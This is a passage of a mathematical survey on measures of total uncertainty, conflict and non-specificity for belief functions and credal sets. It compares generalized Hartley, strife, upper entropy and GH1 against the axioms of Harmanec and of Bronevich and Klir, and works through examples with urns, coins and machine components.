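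GH for the pair is 0.28 × log₂ 1 + 0.38 × log₂ 2 + 0.34 × log₂ 3 = 0.919 bits. Strife requires an inner sum for each set. The sum for "both work" is 0.28 + 0.38 = 0.66, because the single state in this set also belongs to "the second works". The sums for the other two sets are 0.69 and 0.467. Strife is therefore 0.28 × 0.599 + 0.38 × 0.535 + 0.34 × 1.100 = 0.745 bits. The other values follow the same way.

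| In bits | GH | Discord | Strife | GH + discord | GH + strife |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 0.720 | 0.180 | 0.157 | 0.900 | 0.877 |
| Second component | 0.340 | 0.177 | 0.196 | 0.517 | 0.536 |
| Sum for the two | 1.060 | 0.358 | 0.353 | 1.418 | 1.413 |
| The pair | 0.919 | 0.757 | 0.745 | 1.676 | 1.664 |

GH is 0.141 bits lower for the pair than for the components added together, but strife is 0.392 bits higher, so GH plus strife violates subadditivity by about 0.25 bits. GH plus discord violates it by slightly more. GH plus dissonance also violates it, with 1.248 bits for the pair and 1.060 for the components added together.

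The cause is easier to see if we drop the middle piece of evidence and give "both work" and "at least one is broken" mass 0.5 each. These claims contradict each other, so the pair has a full bit of conflict. But "at least one is broken" does not identify which one, so each component considered separately could be working or broken, and most of the contradiction disappears. Non-specificity makes up for little of this loss, because "at least one is broken" rules out only one of the four joint states. Both sums give 1.792 bits for the pair and 1.415 for the components added together.

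Klir and Parviz described the counterexamples to GH plus strife as apparently rare and "very small relative to the amounts of uncertainty involved". Here the violations are 15% and 21% of the pair's total uncertainty, which is not very small. Jiroušek and Kratochvíl tested 22 measures on 2,000 random mass functions for pairs of yes-or-no variables, and only GH was subadditive every time. They left out three measures, including upper entropy, because these were too difficult to compute.

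### From two measures to one

In *A tribute to Klir's research on entropy for belief functions*, Jiroušek and Kratochvíl recall that Klir lectured in Prague in the early 1990s, presenting "about five to seven definitions" and asking which properties mattered most. Klir later called the search for a measure "long, unsuccessful, and often frustrating". Each new definition had corrected a fault in how an earlier one counted conflict between two sets. None of the corrections addressed what happens to conflict when a joint mass function is split into marginals, which is where the sums failed.

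Researchers solved this problem by looking directly for a measure of total uncertainty instead of designing a conflict measure. Several groups independently arrived at upper entropy, the largest Shannon entropy in the credal set. Pellegrini and Brunelli (2026), in *Uncertainty Measures in Evidence Theory*, trace it to work by Inuiguchi and colleagues. Harmanec and Klir proved in 1994 that it meets all five requirements. Upper entropy is 1 bit for the first component, 0.925 bits for the second and 1.925 bits for the pair, so subadditivity holds with equality.

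Adding GH to another measure can preserve subadditivity. In 1993 Yutaka Maeda and Hidetomo Ichihashi added GH to upper entropy, and the resulting measure is additive and subadditive. But its value for total ignorance about a yes-or-no question is two bits, which violates set consistency and range. Upper entropy already includes non-specificity, so adding GH counts it twice.

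## Do the axioms for belief functions determine a single measure?

Upper entropy was the first measure to meet all five of Klir and Wierman's requirements. Whether it is the only acceptable measure depends on the list of axioms. It is the only measure that satisfies the list Harmanec published in 1995, although Harmanec did not manage to prove this. A family of measures satisfies the list used in *Measures of uncertainty for imprecise probabilities* (Bronevich and Klir, 2010). Choosing one of them requires deciding how much more uncertain ignorance is than a fair coin.

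### Computing upper entropy

In symbols, the upper entropy of a mass function m is

S^∗(m) = max of −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), over all p with p(A) ≥ Bel(A) for every event A

The credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but a short algorithm finds the right one. Harmanec's 1999 survey credits it to two groups working independently:

1. Divide the belief in each event by the number of outcomes in it, and pick the event A with the highest result.
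2. Give every outcome in A that result as its probability.
3. Remove the outcomes in A. For any event B among the remaining outcomes, the new belief is Bel(A ∪ B) − Bel(A). Repeat until no outcomes remain.

An event's belief divided by its number of outcomes is the lowest average probability that the evidence allows for those outcomes. The evidence forces the most concentration in the event where this minimum is highest. Entropy is maximized by giving that event only its minimum probability and spreading it evenly over the outcomes.

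In the urn, blue has the highest belief per outcome, at 0.5, compared with 1/3 for the whole set, 0.25 for each pair, and 0 for red and green separately. Blue therefore gets probability 0.5. After blue is removed, the belief in "red or green" is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or 0.25 per outcome, while red and green separately still have 0. Red and green therefore get probability 0.25 each, and the resulting distribution over red, green and blue is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), with an entropy of 1.5 bits.

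The event with the highest belief per outcome can also contain more than one outcome. In the example of the two machine components, "both work" is a single state with belief 0.28, but "the second works" contains two states and has belief 0.66, or 0.33 per state. The algorithm gives 0.33 to each of these two states and 0.17 to each of the other two, which produces the 1.925 bits quoted earlier.

The first step has to compare every event. Moral-García and Abellán (2020), in *Maximum of entropy for belief intervals under Evidence Theory*, consider this too complex for practical use. They propose keeping only the belief and plausibility of single outcomes and maximising entropy within those limits. The result is never smaller than upper entropy but can be larger. For the two components it is 1.997 bits, because the limits on single outcomes do not capture that "the second works" has belief 0.66.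 The values for the separate components add up to only 1.925 bits, so the substitute violates subadditivity in its usual form. Moral-García and Abellán redefine the marginals to restore it. Pellegrini and Brunelli write that current methods can compute upper entropy itself efficiently in all but extreme cases.

### Harmanec's axioms

Harmanec's axioms apply to a measure U on mass functions. In the table, m₁ and m₂ are the marginals of a mass function m on pairs.

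| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| R0, functionality | Every mass function on a finite set has a value | U(m) is a real number |
| R1, label independence | Renaming the outcomes changes nothing | U(π(m)) = U(m) for any one-to-one renaming π |
| R2, continuity | Moving a little mass changes the value only a little | U is continuous in x when mass x moves from one set to another |
| R3, expansibility | Adding an outcome that the evidence rules out changes nothing | U(m on X ∪ {z}) = U(m on X) |
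| R4, subadditivity | The whole is at most as uncertain as its parts combined | U(m) ≤ U(m₁) + U(m₂) |
| R5, additivity | Uncertainties add up for variables that do not interact | U(m) = U(m₁) + U(m₂) |
| R6, monotone dispensability | Moving mass from a set to a larger set containing it never lowers the value | U(m) ≤ U(m′) if m′ results from such a move |
| R7, probabilistic normalisation | A fair coin has one bit | U = 1 if m({heads}) = m({tails}) = ½ |
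| R8, non-specificity normalisation | An unknown coin has one bit | U = 1 if m({heads, tails}) = 1 |

Klir and Wierman required a measure to reduce to Shannon entropy for probability distributions and to the Hartley measure when all the mass is on one set. Harmanec derives both results from axioms. For probability distributions, the theorem of Aczél, Forte and Ng shows that R1, R3, R4 and R5 allow only combinations of Shannon and Hartley entropy. Continuity removes the Hartley part, and R7 sets the unit. When all the mass is on one set, R1 and R3 make the value depend only on the set's size. The value is additive by R5 and never decreases with size by R6, so it is a logarithm by Rényi's theorem. R8 sets the base to 2.

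The range, from 0 to log₂|X| bits, also follows. Moving all the mass to the whole set X cannot lower the value, so U(m) is at most log₂|X|. If we write the outcome down twice, the pair of copies is as uncertain as the outcome itself, and each marginal is m. Subadditivity then gives U(m) ≤ 2U(m), so U(m) ≥ 0.

Upper entropy meets all the axioms, and Harmanec proved that it is the smallest measure that does. Let U be any measure that meets the axioms, and let p be any distribution in the credal set of a mass function m. By Dempster's theorem, we can obtain p by dividing the mass of each set among its elements. The proof reverses this division, starting from p, where U equals Shannon entropy, and returning each share of mass from a single outcome to the set it came from. Each step moves mass from a set to a larger one, so U never decreases, by R6. This ends at m, so U(m) is at least the entropy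 of p. This holds for every p in the credal set, so U(m) is at least the upper entropy.

For the urn, we start with the probabilities (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), which have an entropy of 1.5 bits, and move the 0.25 on red and the 0.25 on green to {red, green}. Under the axioms, this move cannot lower the uncertainty, so every measure that meets them gives the urn at least 1.5 bits. The range axiom limits the value to at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

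### Why no other measure meets them

A standard argument from information theory, which none of the papers discussed here uses, shows that there are no larger measures. It therefore removes the need for a principle Harmanec suggested in case larger measures existed, which was to prefer the smallest measure to avoid attributing more uncertainty to a belief function than necessary. Harmanec found this principle less appealing than the axioms.

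Suppose the evidence about a lamp has mass 0.8 on "it works" and mass 0.2 on the set of both possibilities. The distribution (0.8, 0.2) has the largest entropy in the credal set, 0.722 bits. We want to show that U cannot be larger than this.

If n such lamps don't interact, then by additivity the uncertainty about all of them is n U(m). Each set that carries mass in the joint mass function specifies that certain lamps work and leaves the rest unspecified. When n is large, almost all the mass is on sets that leave about 20% of the lamps unspecified. Only unspecified lamps can be broken, so these sets all lie inside the set T of states with at most slightly more than 20% of the lamps broken. T has about 2^(0.722n) states. Moving the mass to T cannot lower the uncertainty, and the uncertainty of T is the logarithm of its size. So n U(m) is at most about 0.722n, and U(m) is at most 0.722.

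A small mass δ lies on sets that leave too many lamps unspecified and do not fit into T. We can replace the set of all states with the larger set of all pairs of a state in T and a string of n bits, where T corresponds to the string of zeros. After we move δ to this larger set, the state in T and the string do not interact, so their uncertainties add. By subadditivity, the string contributes at most n times the uncertainty of one bit that has mass 1 − δ on 0 and δ on {0, 1}. By continuity, this uncertainty approaches zero as δ does, so the error per lamp disappears as n grows.

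The same argument works for every mass function. Let q be the distribution with the largest entropy in the credal set, and let T now contain the sequences of outcomes whose average −log₂ q(x) is at most slightly above the upper entropy. Each sequence in T has probability at least about 2^(−n S^∗(m)) under q, so there are at most about 2^(n S^∗(m)) of them. A lemma in Bronevich and Rozenberg's paper implies that no distribution in the credal set gives −log₂ q(x) a higher average than q does. The average therefore stays at the upper entropy even if we always pick the outcome in each set that is least probable under q, and almost all the mass again lies on subsets of T.

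Together with Harmanec's minimality theorem, this makes upper entropy the only measure that satisfies R0 to R8. Anyone who wants a different measure has to give up one of these axioms, most obviously R8. R8 is a substantive assumption that an unknown coin is exactly as uncertain as a fair one. Harmanec presents R7 and R8 as choices of unit, which ensure that conflict and non-specificity are both in bits, but a measure has only one unit, and R7 already fixes it.

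### The axioms of Bronevich and Klir

Bronevich and Klir (2008), in *Axioms for uncertainty measures on belief functions and credal sets*, first proposed a system that would apply equally to belief functions and to credal sets. In the fuller version of 2010, as Bronevich and Rozenberg restate it, there are three measures: total uncertainty T, conflict C and non-specificity N. All three are non-negative. The axioms for belief functions are:

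- B1, boundary condition: N(m) = 0 if m is a probability distribution, and C(m) = 0 if all the mass is on one set.
- B2, expansibility and label independence: renaming outcomes or adding impossible ones changes none of the three measures.
- B3, monotonicity under mapping: T(φ(m)) ≤ T(m) for any function φ that merges or relabels outcomes.
- B4, monotonicity: if Bel₁(A) ≤ Bel₂(A) for every event A, then T(m₁) ≥ T(m₂) and N(m₁) ≥ N(m₂).
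- B5, first additivity property: T(m) = T(m₁) + T(m₂) if the variables do not interact and one of them has all its mass on a single set.
- B6, second additivity property: if the marginal of the second variable is a probability distribution p, then T(m) = Σ p(y) T(m|y) + T(p), where m|y is the mass function for the first variable given the value y.
- B7, subadditivity: T(m) ≤ T(m₁) + T(m₂).
- B8, disaggregation: T(m) = C(m) + N(m).

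B6 is the chain rule from Shannon's theorem, and this rule is not in Harmanec's list. However, Bronevich and Klir do not require continuity, and they require additivity only in the special cases covered by B5 and B6.

B4 is stronger than R6. Suppose one mass function puts 0.5 on {x1, x2} and 0.5 on {x2, x3}, and a second puts 0.5 on {x2} and 0.5 on all three outcomes. The first gives no event more belief than the second does, so B4 requires the first to be at least as uncertain. R6 does not order the two, because getting from the second to the first would require moving mass off the whole set, and there is no larger set to move it to. Upper entropy is 1.585 bits for the first and 1.5 bits for the second, as B4 requires.

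If T and T′ are measures of total uncertainty that meet these axioms, so is any sum of positive multiples of them, because each axiom is an equation or inequality that still holds after adding and rescaling. The measures that meet the axioms therefore form a convex cone, which includes both upper entropy and GH. GH qualifies even though it assigns zero uncertainty to a fair coin, because B1 to B8 don't require that uncertainty to be positive.

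### Two normalisations

Let a be the value of T for an unknown coin, and b its value for a fair coin. These two numbers locate T within the cone. The credal set of the unknown coin contains the fair coin, so B4 implies a ≥ b. The other axioms imply that T equals a times log₂|A| when all the mass is on a set A, and b times the Shannon entropy for a probability distribution.

For the urn, a and b determine the total uncertainty. By B6, it is b + a/2, where b comes from the question "blue or not?" and a/2 from "red or green?". Upper entropy has a = b = 1, so it gives 1.5 bits. GH has a = 1 and b = 0, so it gives 0.5 bits. The same calculation works whenever the sets that carry mass do not overlap, so measures with the same a and b can differ only when some of those sets overlap.

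The axioms also limit the disagreement for overlapping sets. Recall Pichon's picture of evidence as a coded message, and suppose that each set A has its own code, which the sender uses with probability m(A). Let H(m) = −Σ m(A) log₂ m(A) be the Shannon entropy of the code. By B6, the code and the outcome together have uncertainty b H(m) + a GH(m). If we ignore the code and keep only the outcome, we merge possibilities, so by B3 the uncertainty cannot rise. By B7, the uncertainty of the outcome plus that of the code is at least that of the two together. These inequalities give

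a GH(m) ≤ T(m) ≤ a GH(m) + b H(m)

If b = 0, the two limits coincide and T must equal a·GH. GH is therefore the only measure of total uncertainty in the cone that assigns zero uncertainty to every probability distribution. Ramer (1987), in *Uniqueness of information measure in the theory of evidence*, had already singled out GH for belief functions. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) credits the uniqueness of GH to a 1987 paper by Klir and Mariano, but their theorem concerns possibility theory, where the sets that carry mass are nested.

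If a = b, the limits do not fix a single value of T. With a = b = 1, the lamp has a GH of 0.2 bits and a code entropy of 0.722 bits, so T lies between 0.2 and 0.922. Monotonicity raises the lower limit to the upper entropy, 0.722. Bronevich and Rozenberg, who restated the results in 2021, write only that the class of measures with a = b is "non-empty", since upper entropy belongs to it. The argument with many lamps does not prove uniqueness here, because it requires additivity for any two variables that do not interact, which B5 and B6 do not guarantee. Adding this requirement to B1 to B8 again makes upper entropy the only measure with a = b = 1, but whether it is unique without the requirement remains an open question.

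### What upper entropy cannot distinguish

If a = b, every credal set on n outcomes that contains the uniform distribution has the same total uncertainty, however large or small the set is. This holds whether or not the measure is unique. By monotonicity, the uncertainty of such a set is at least that of the uniform distribution, b log₂ n, and at most that of total ignorance, a log₂ n. Since a = b, these bounds are equal. For example, a coin whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 has one bit of uncertainty, as do a fair coin and a coin whose chance of heads is unknown.

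Upper entropy can also miss changes to a credal set when the distribution with the highest entropy is not uniform. If we know only that at least half the balls in the urn are blue, rather than exactly half, the mass function puts 0.5 on blue and 0.5 on the set of all three colours. The credal set grows from a line segment to a triangle and includes the distribution in which every ball is blue. But the distribution with the highest entropy is still (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), so upper entropy stays at 1.5 bits. Bronevich and Rozenberg's lemma identifies the largest credal set in which a given distribution has the highest entropy. For (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) it is this triangle, and for the uniform distribution it is the set of all distributions.

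Combining GH with upper entropy removes this particular insensitivity. The table gives the values in bits.

| Measure | Fair coin | Chance of heads 0.4 to 0.6 | Unknown coin | Exactly half blue | At least half blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GH | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.792 |
| Upper entropy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Upper entropy + GH | 1 | 1.2 | 2 | 2 | 2.292 |

The sum of GH and upper entropy is Maeda and Ichihashi's measure of 1993. It belongs to the cone, with a = 2 and b = 1, so it satisfies B1 to B8. The earlier objection that it counts non-specificity twice assumes that an unknown coin should have one bit of uncertainty, which B1 to B8 do not require. More generally, (a − b) GH plus b times upper entropy satisfies the axioms for every a ≥ b ≥ 0. The axioms therefore give no reason to prefer treating an unknown coin as exactly as uncertain as a fair coin over treating it as 1.3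 times or twice as uncertain. Abellán and Moral observe that anyone who considers ignorance more uncertain than a uniform distribution must allow values above log₂|X|.

Jiroušek and Kratochvíl encountered the insensitivity when they looked for a measure that falls whenever evidence becomes more specific. Upper entropy often stays the same when mass moves from a set to one of its subsets, because the uniform distribution often remains in the credal set. The sum always falls because GH always falls.

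Insensitivity also makes upper entropy unreliable for detecting connections between variables. In Klir's example of two switches, the evidence that they are in the same position is as strong as the evidence that they are in opposite positions. The uniform distribution over the four joint states is in the credal set, so upper entropy is 2 bits for the pair and 1 bit for each switch. The difference between the switches' total and the pair's value is zero, as it would be if there were no evidence about how the switches are related. When GH is added to upper entropy, the pair has 3 bits and each switch has 2, so the difference is 1 bit. Vejnarová had found that upper entropy can give equality in subadditivity for variables that interact. Harmanec concluded that every measure satisfying R0 to R8 must have this defect.

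Moral-García and Abellán don't count this insensitivity against upper entropy. They require a total uncertainty measure to respond to changes in the evidence either directly or through its conflict and non-specificity parts, and an increase in one part may cancel a decrease in the other.

Even the sum can be the same for two mass functions that differ in uncertainty. Abellán and Moral compare two mass functions on three outcomes. The first puts 0.4 on the whole set and 0.2 on each single outcome. The second puts 0.2 on the whole set, about 0.317 on {x2, x3} and about 0.161 on each single outcome. They consider the first more uncertain because it is symmetrical, while the second favours x2 and x3. But both credal sets contain the uniform distribution, so the upper entropy is 1.585 bits for each. GH is also the same for each, at 0.634 bits, so the sum is 2.219 bits in both cases.

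Abellán and Moral separate them by adding a third term, which measures how far the uniform distribution lies inside the credal set. The term is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the uniform distribution and any distribution on the set's boundary. It adds 0.063 bits for the symmetrical mass function and only 0.002 for the other. The extended measure is still monotone and subadditive, but it is no longer additive. It also violates expansibility, because if we add an outcome that the evidence rules out, the uniform distribution on the longer list falls outside the credal set and the extra term drops to zero.

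## What goes wrong when the axioms are extended to all credal sets?

Most credal sets do not come from a belief function, so axioms about masses do not apply to them. Bronevich and Klir therefore wrote a second version of their axioms that refers only to the distributions in the credal set. Upper entropy satisfies this version too, but GH is harder to extend. GH measures only non-specificity, yet it satisfies every axiom for total uncertainty on belief functions. No measure of non-specificity alone can satisfy all the axioms on credal sets in general.

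### The axioms for credal sets

The measures are again total uncertainty T, conflict C and non-specificity N. For a credal set K on pairs, K₁ and K₂ are the sets of marginal distributions. In the list that Bronevich and Rozenberg give, C2 (expansibility and label independence), C3 (monotonicity under mapping), C7 (subadditivity) and C8 (disaggregation) are the same as B2, B3, B7 and B8, with credal sets in place of mass functions. The other four are:

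- C1, boundary condition: N(K) = 0 if K contains a single distribution, and C(K) = 0 if K contains every distribution on some set A.
- C4, monotonicity: if K contains K′, then T(K) ≥ T(K′) and N(K) ≥ N(K′).
- C5, first additivity property: T(K) = T(K₁) + T(K₂) if K₁ contains every distribution on some set A, and K contains every joint distribution whose marginals lie in K₁ and K₂.
- C6, second additivity property: suppose the outcomes fall into separate groups with known probabilities wᵢ, each group has its own credal set Kᵢ, and K contains every combination of one distribution from each Kᵢ. Then T(K) = Σ wᵢ T(Kᵢ) + T(w).

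Bronevich and Rozenberg also state C6 for two variables, one of which has a known distribution, and treat the two versions as equivalent. They are equivalent only if the conditional distributions can vary separately. Suppose a fair toss selects one of two boxes. One box holds a fair coin and the other a two-headed coin, but we don't know which is which. Either box might hold the fair coin, so the result from each box has an upper entropy of 1 bit. The two-variable version adds this to the 1 bit for the choice of box, giving 2 bits. But the boxes can't both hold the fair coin, so the upper entropy of the box and the result together is only 1.81 bits. Upper entropy therefore satisfies C6 only in the version with groups.

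Upper entropy satisfies the other axioms. Merging outcomes never raises the entropy of any distribution, so it cannot raise the maximum. Enlarging the credal set only adds candidates for the maximum, so the maximum cannot fall. Subadditivity holds because the entropy of the highest-entropy joint distribution is at most the sum of the entropies of its marginals, and these are at most the upper entropies of K₁ and K₂.

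### Two coins with an unknown connection

In the earlier example, two fair coins may always agree, always disagree, or do anything in between. If we list the outcomes as heads-heads, heads-tails, tails-heads and tails-tails, the credal set is the line segment between (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5). Bronevich and Rozenberg use this set to show that no extension of GH can satisfy all the axioms.

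Each coin is fair under every distribution in the set, so each marginal credal set contains a single distribution and has zero non-specificity. If N is subadditive, the non-specificity of the pair must also be zero.

Merging the outcomes into "same" and "different" gives a credal set in which the probability of "same" can be anything from 0 to 1. This set represents total ignorance between two alternatives, so its non-specificity is positive under any reasonable measure. If merging never raises N, the non-specificity of the pair must be positive too. So N cannot have both properties.

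The example narrows the choice of T but does not make the system inconsistent, because C3 and C7 apply to T and not to N. As before, let a be the total uncertainty of an unknown coin and b that of a fair coin. The total uncertainty of the pair is at most 2b by C7 and at least a by C3, so a ≤ 2b. On belief functions, the axioms allowed any a ≥ b ≥ 0, including b = 0, which gives GH. On credal sets, someone who considers an unknown coin three times as uncertain as a fair one has to give up C3 or C7.

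### Extending GH through the Möbius inverse

Abellán and Moral (1999), in *A Non-specificity Measure for Convex Sets of Probability Distributions*, extended GH in the most direct way. They kept the formula and replaced the masses with the Möbius weights of the lower probability:

GH1(K) = Σ m(A) log₂|A|

For the two coins, the events "first coin heads", "first coin tails", "second coin heads" and "second coin tails" each contain two outcomes and have weight 0.5. The four sets of three outcomes each have weight −0.5, and the whole set has weight 1. So GH1 is 4 × 0.5 × 1 − 4 × 0.5 × 1.585 + 1 × 2 = 0.83 bits. This violates subadditivity because it is above zero, the upper limit under subadditivity here, and it violates monotonicity under mapping because it is below the merged set's 1 bit.

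With negative weights in the sum, it is not obvious that GH1 is monotone or even non-negative. Abellán and Moral proved that it is both. With three outcomes, we can see why by writing GH1 in terms of lower probabilities:

GH1 = 1.585 − 0.415 × (sum over single outcomes) − 0.585 × (sum over pairs)

The coefficients of the lower probabilities in GH1 are negative for any number of outcomes, because they come from successive differences of the logarithm, which alternate in sign. Enlarging the credal set can only reduce the lower probabilities, so it can only raise GH1. *Measuring Uncertainty with Imprecision Indices* (Bronevich and Lepskiy, 2007) describes all measures of this kind, which start from a maximum for total ignorance and subtract a non-negative multiple of each event's lower probability. The logarithm gives one of many sets of coefficients that qualify.

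Abellán and Moral also claimed that GH1 is subadditive, but their proof assumes that every joint distribution in the credal set is a mixture of products of marginal distributions. For the two coins, the only such product is the uniform distribution, so the proof does not cover coins that may be connected. Bronevich and Lepskiy noted in 2007 that a measure cannot be subadditive if it rises whenever the lower probabilities fall. They left subadditivity out of their axioms because they thought it concerned a different kind of uncertainty, the incompleteness of information.

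### When non-specificity exceeds total uncertainty

GH1 depends only on the lower probabilities, so it has the same value for any two credal sets that share them. Abellán and Moral give an example with three outcomes. One credal set is the line segment between (0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0). The other also includes (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), which makes it a quadrilateral. GH1 is 1 bit for both.

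Abellán and Moral defend this result. In the segment, all the probability can move from x3 to the other two outcomes, half to each. The quadrilateral allows the same move in two steps, which they do not count as extra imprecision. They had first tried to base a measure on the volume of the credal set, but a line segment has no volume, even when it represents total ignorance between two outcomes.

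A larger example from Bronevich and Rozenberg is harder to defend. It amounts to a race with 100 runners: one favourite, 35 middling runners and 64 outsiders. We know only that the favourite is at least as likely to win as the 64 outsiders combined. Entropy is highest when the favourite has probability 64/408, each middling runner 8/408 and each outsider 1/408. The upper entropy is then ln 51 nats, or 5.67 bits.

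To find GH1, we need the lower probability of each event. If an event leaves out the favourite or a middling runner, that runner might be certain to win, so the event's lower probability is 0. If it leaves out only outsiders, they can have a combined probability of at most one half, because the favourite must match them. The lower probability is then 0.5. The Möbius weights are therefore 0.5 on the leading 36 runners and 0.5 on all 100, and

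GH1 = ½ ln 36 + ½ ln 100 = ln 60, or 5.91 bits.

Non-specificity is now larger than total uncertainty. Conflict, defined as upper entropy minus GH1, is therefore −0.23 bits, which violates the requirement that all three measures be non-negative. As the number of runners grows, the excess of non-specificity over total uncertainty approaches one bit if the leading group remains a quarter of the runners, and more if the group is a smaller share.

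Subtracting GH1 from the upper entropy can give a negative number because the upper entropy is that of the original credal set, while GH1 is the non-specificity of a much larger one. The larger set contains every distribution consistent with the original set's lower probabilities. These require the leading 36 to have at least half the probability between them, but they don't require the favourite alone to match the outsiders. The larger set therefore has an upper entropy of 6.58 bits. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* still describes this subtraction as a way to obtain aleatoric uncertainty from a credal set.

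 The same 2026 paper also objects that GH1 scales badly, since the sum runs over every subset of the outcomes.

### Additivity depends on what independence means

C5 requires additivity only when nothing is known about one of the variables beyond a set of possible values. Harmanec's additivity axiom covers any two variables that do not interact, which for belief functions means that the joint masses are products of the marginal masses. A general credal set has no masses to multiply, so a similar axiom needs a definition of independence. *Is the Volume of a Credal Set a Good Measure for Epistemic Uncertainty?* (2023) includes additivity among its axioms but refers only to "a suitable notion" of independence, without defining it.

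Couso, Moral and Walley (1999), in *Examples of Independence for Imprecise Probabilities*, show how much depends on the definition. They imagine two urns with ten balls each. The first has 5 red balls, 2 white balls and 3 of unknown colour, so the chance of red is between 0.5 and 0.8. The second has 3 red, 3 white and 4 unknown, so the chance is between 0.3 and 0.7. We draw one ball from each. The possible assumptions include:

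- Unknown interaction: the draws may be connected in any way. For example, one random number might select the ball from both urns. C5 uses this joint set.
- Random set independence: the draws are independent, but the balls of unknown colour are blank, and someone paints them after the draw, possibly coordinating the two colours. This corresponds to multiplying masses.
- Epistemic irrelevance: learning the first colour does not change the range of probabilities for the second. It may still change which probability in that range is the true one.
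- Epistemic independence: the same holds in both directions.
- Strong independence: the draws are independent, and any composition of one urn is compatible with any composition of the other.

Each assumption allows fewer joint distributions than the one before it. Couso and colleagues calculate the range of probabilities for drawing two balls of the same colour. The last two columns add the upper entropy and GH1 of each joint credal set, in bits.

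| Assumption | Chance of the same colour | Upper entropy | GH1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown interaction | 0 to 1 | 2 | 1.115 |
| Random set independence | 0.21 to 0.79 | 2 | 0.700 |
| Epistemic irrelevance | 0.30 to 0.70 | 2 | 0.669 |
| Epistemic independence | 0.32 to 0.68 | 2 | 0.662 |
| Strong independence | 0.38 to 0.62 | 2 | 0.642 |
| Sum for the separate urns | | 2 | 0.700 |

Upper entropy is additive under all five assumptions, because the joint set always contains the product of the two marginal distributions with the highest entropy. GH1 equals the sum of the marginal values only under random set independence, the case for which Abellán and Moral proved additivity. Under unknown interaction, it exceeds the sum by more than half, because nothing is known about how the draws are connected.

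Upper entropy is not additive if we know something about how the urns are related. Couso and colleagues consider independent draws when the seven balls of unknown colour are all the same colour. The upper entropy of the pair is then 1.95 bits, less than the 2-bit total for the separate urns. Although the draws are physically independent, we can learn about one urn's composition from the other's.

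Walley, Couso and Moral do not agree on a general definition of independence. Walley prefers the epistemic versions, which can be interpreted directly in terms of the bets a person would accept. Couso and Moral think strong independence is suitable whenever the two results have causally unrelated origins, even without an underlying random mechanism.

### Three other measures of non-specificity

Bronevich and Klir proposed a different extension, GH2, which approximates a credal set K from inside. GH2 is the largest GH of any belief function whose credal set is contained in K. It is subadditive and never exceeds upper entropy. The upper entropy bound holds because GH never exceeds upper entropy on belief functions, and a credal set contained in K cannot have a higher upper entropy than K.

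But GH2 can be zero even when a credal set has non-specificity. A belief function's credal set, unless it is a single distribution, contains two distributions that differ only in how they divide some probability between two outcomes. The segment for the two coins contains no such pair, since moving along it changes all four probabilities. The only belief functions whose credal sets fit inside the segment are therefore single distributions, so its GH2 is zero.

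Another candidate is the difference between upper entropy and lower entropy, the smallest Shannon entropy in the credal set. This candidate uses lower entropy to measure conflict. It violates monotonicity under mapping even for the urn from the running example. The urn's upper entropy is 1.5 bits and its lower entropy is 1 bit, so the difference is 0.5 bits. For someone who cannot tell blue from green, the chance of red is between 0 and 0.5. Upper entropy falls to 1 bit, and lower entropy falls to 0 because there may be no red balls, so the difference rises to 1 bit.

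Bronevich and Rozenberg add a measure based on contradiction. They call two distributions fully contradictory if some bet has the best possible expected payoff under one and the worst possible under the other. This happens exactly when no outcome has positive probability under both. Their measure is the logarithm of the largest number of distributions in K that all fully contradict one another. Total ignorance about a set A gives log₂|A|, because for each outcome in A, K contains a distribution that makes it certain. For the two coins, "always the same" fully contradicts "always different", so the value is 1 bit.

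Merging outcomes never raises this measure, but it is not additive. Suppose we know nothing about a coin, and we know only that none of a second variable's three outcomes has a probability above one half. The measure is 1 bit for the coin and 0 for the second variable, because any two distributions for the second variable share an outcome. The six joint outcomes can be divided into three pairs, each containing two different values of the second variable. Assigning probability one half to each member of a pair gives three mutually contradictory distributions, one per pair, so the joint value is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, which exceeds the sum of 1 bit.

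The table compares the four measures, in bits. The forecasters are the two from earlier, with forecasts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4).

| Measure | Two coins | "Same" or "different" | Urn | Two forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper minus lower entropy | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.285 |
| GH1 | 0.830 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| GH2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Contradiction-based | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The contradiction-based measure is zero for the urn because every distribution gives blue a probability of one half, so no two are fully contradictory. Bronevich and Rozenberg suggest making the measure more sensitive by counting distributions that differ by at least ε in the probability they give some event, but they don't investigate this version. With ε = 0.5, the urn gets 1 bit, but an unknown coin gets log₂ 3 bits because heads probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1 all count as different, so the measure no longer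 agrees with the Hartley measure.

### Which property to give up

Bronevich and Rozenberg summarise the properties of the four measures in a table. Weak sensitivity means that N is zero only if the credal set is a single distribution. Strong sensitivity means that N rises whenever the credal set grows. Disaggregation means that upper entropy minus N can serve as a measure of conflict.

| Property | Upper minus lower entropy | GH1 | GH2 | Contradiction-based |
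|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary condition | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Monotonicity under mapping | no | no | no | yes |
| First additivity property | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Second additivity property | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Subadditivity | no | no | yes | no |
| Weak sensitivity | yes | yes | no | no |
| Strong sensitivity | no | no | no | no |
| Disaggregation | yes | no | yes | yes |

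Bronevich and Rozenberg consider sensitivity and monotonicity under mapping more important for non-specificity than subadditivity. The two-coin example supports this view, because all the non-specificity is in the connection between the coins, which the marginals leave out. Klir made the same point about conflict with the two-switch example, where all the conflict was in the connection between the switches. There is no more reason to require subadditivity of the non-specificity part than of the conflict part, as long as the total is subadditive.

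Monotonicity under mapping has a better justification. Every distribution in the merged credal set comes from one in the original set, and two distributions that differ after merging must have differed before. Merging therefore cannot add doubt about which distribution is correct.

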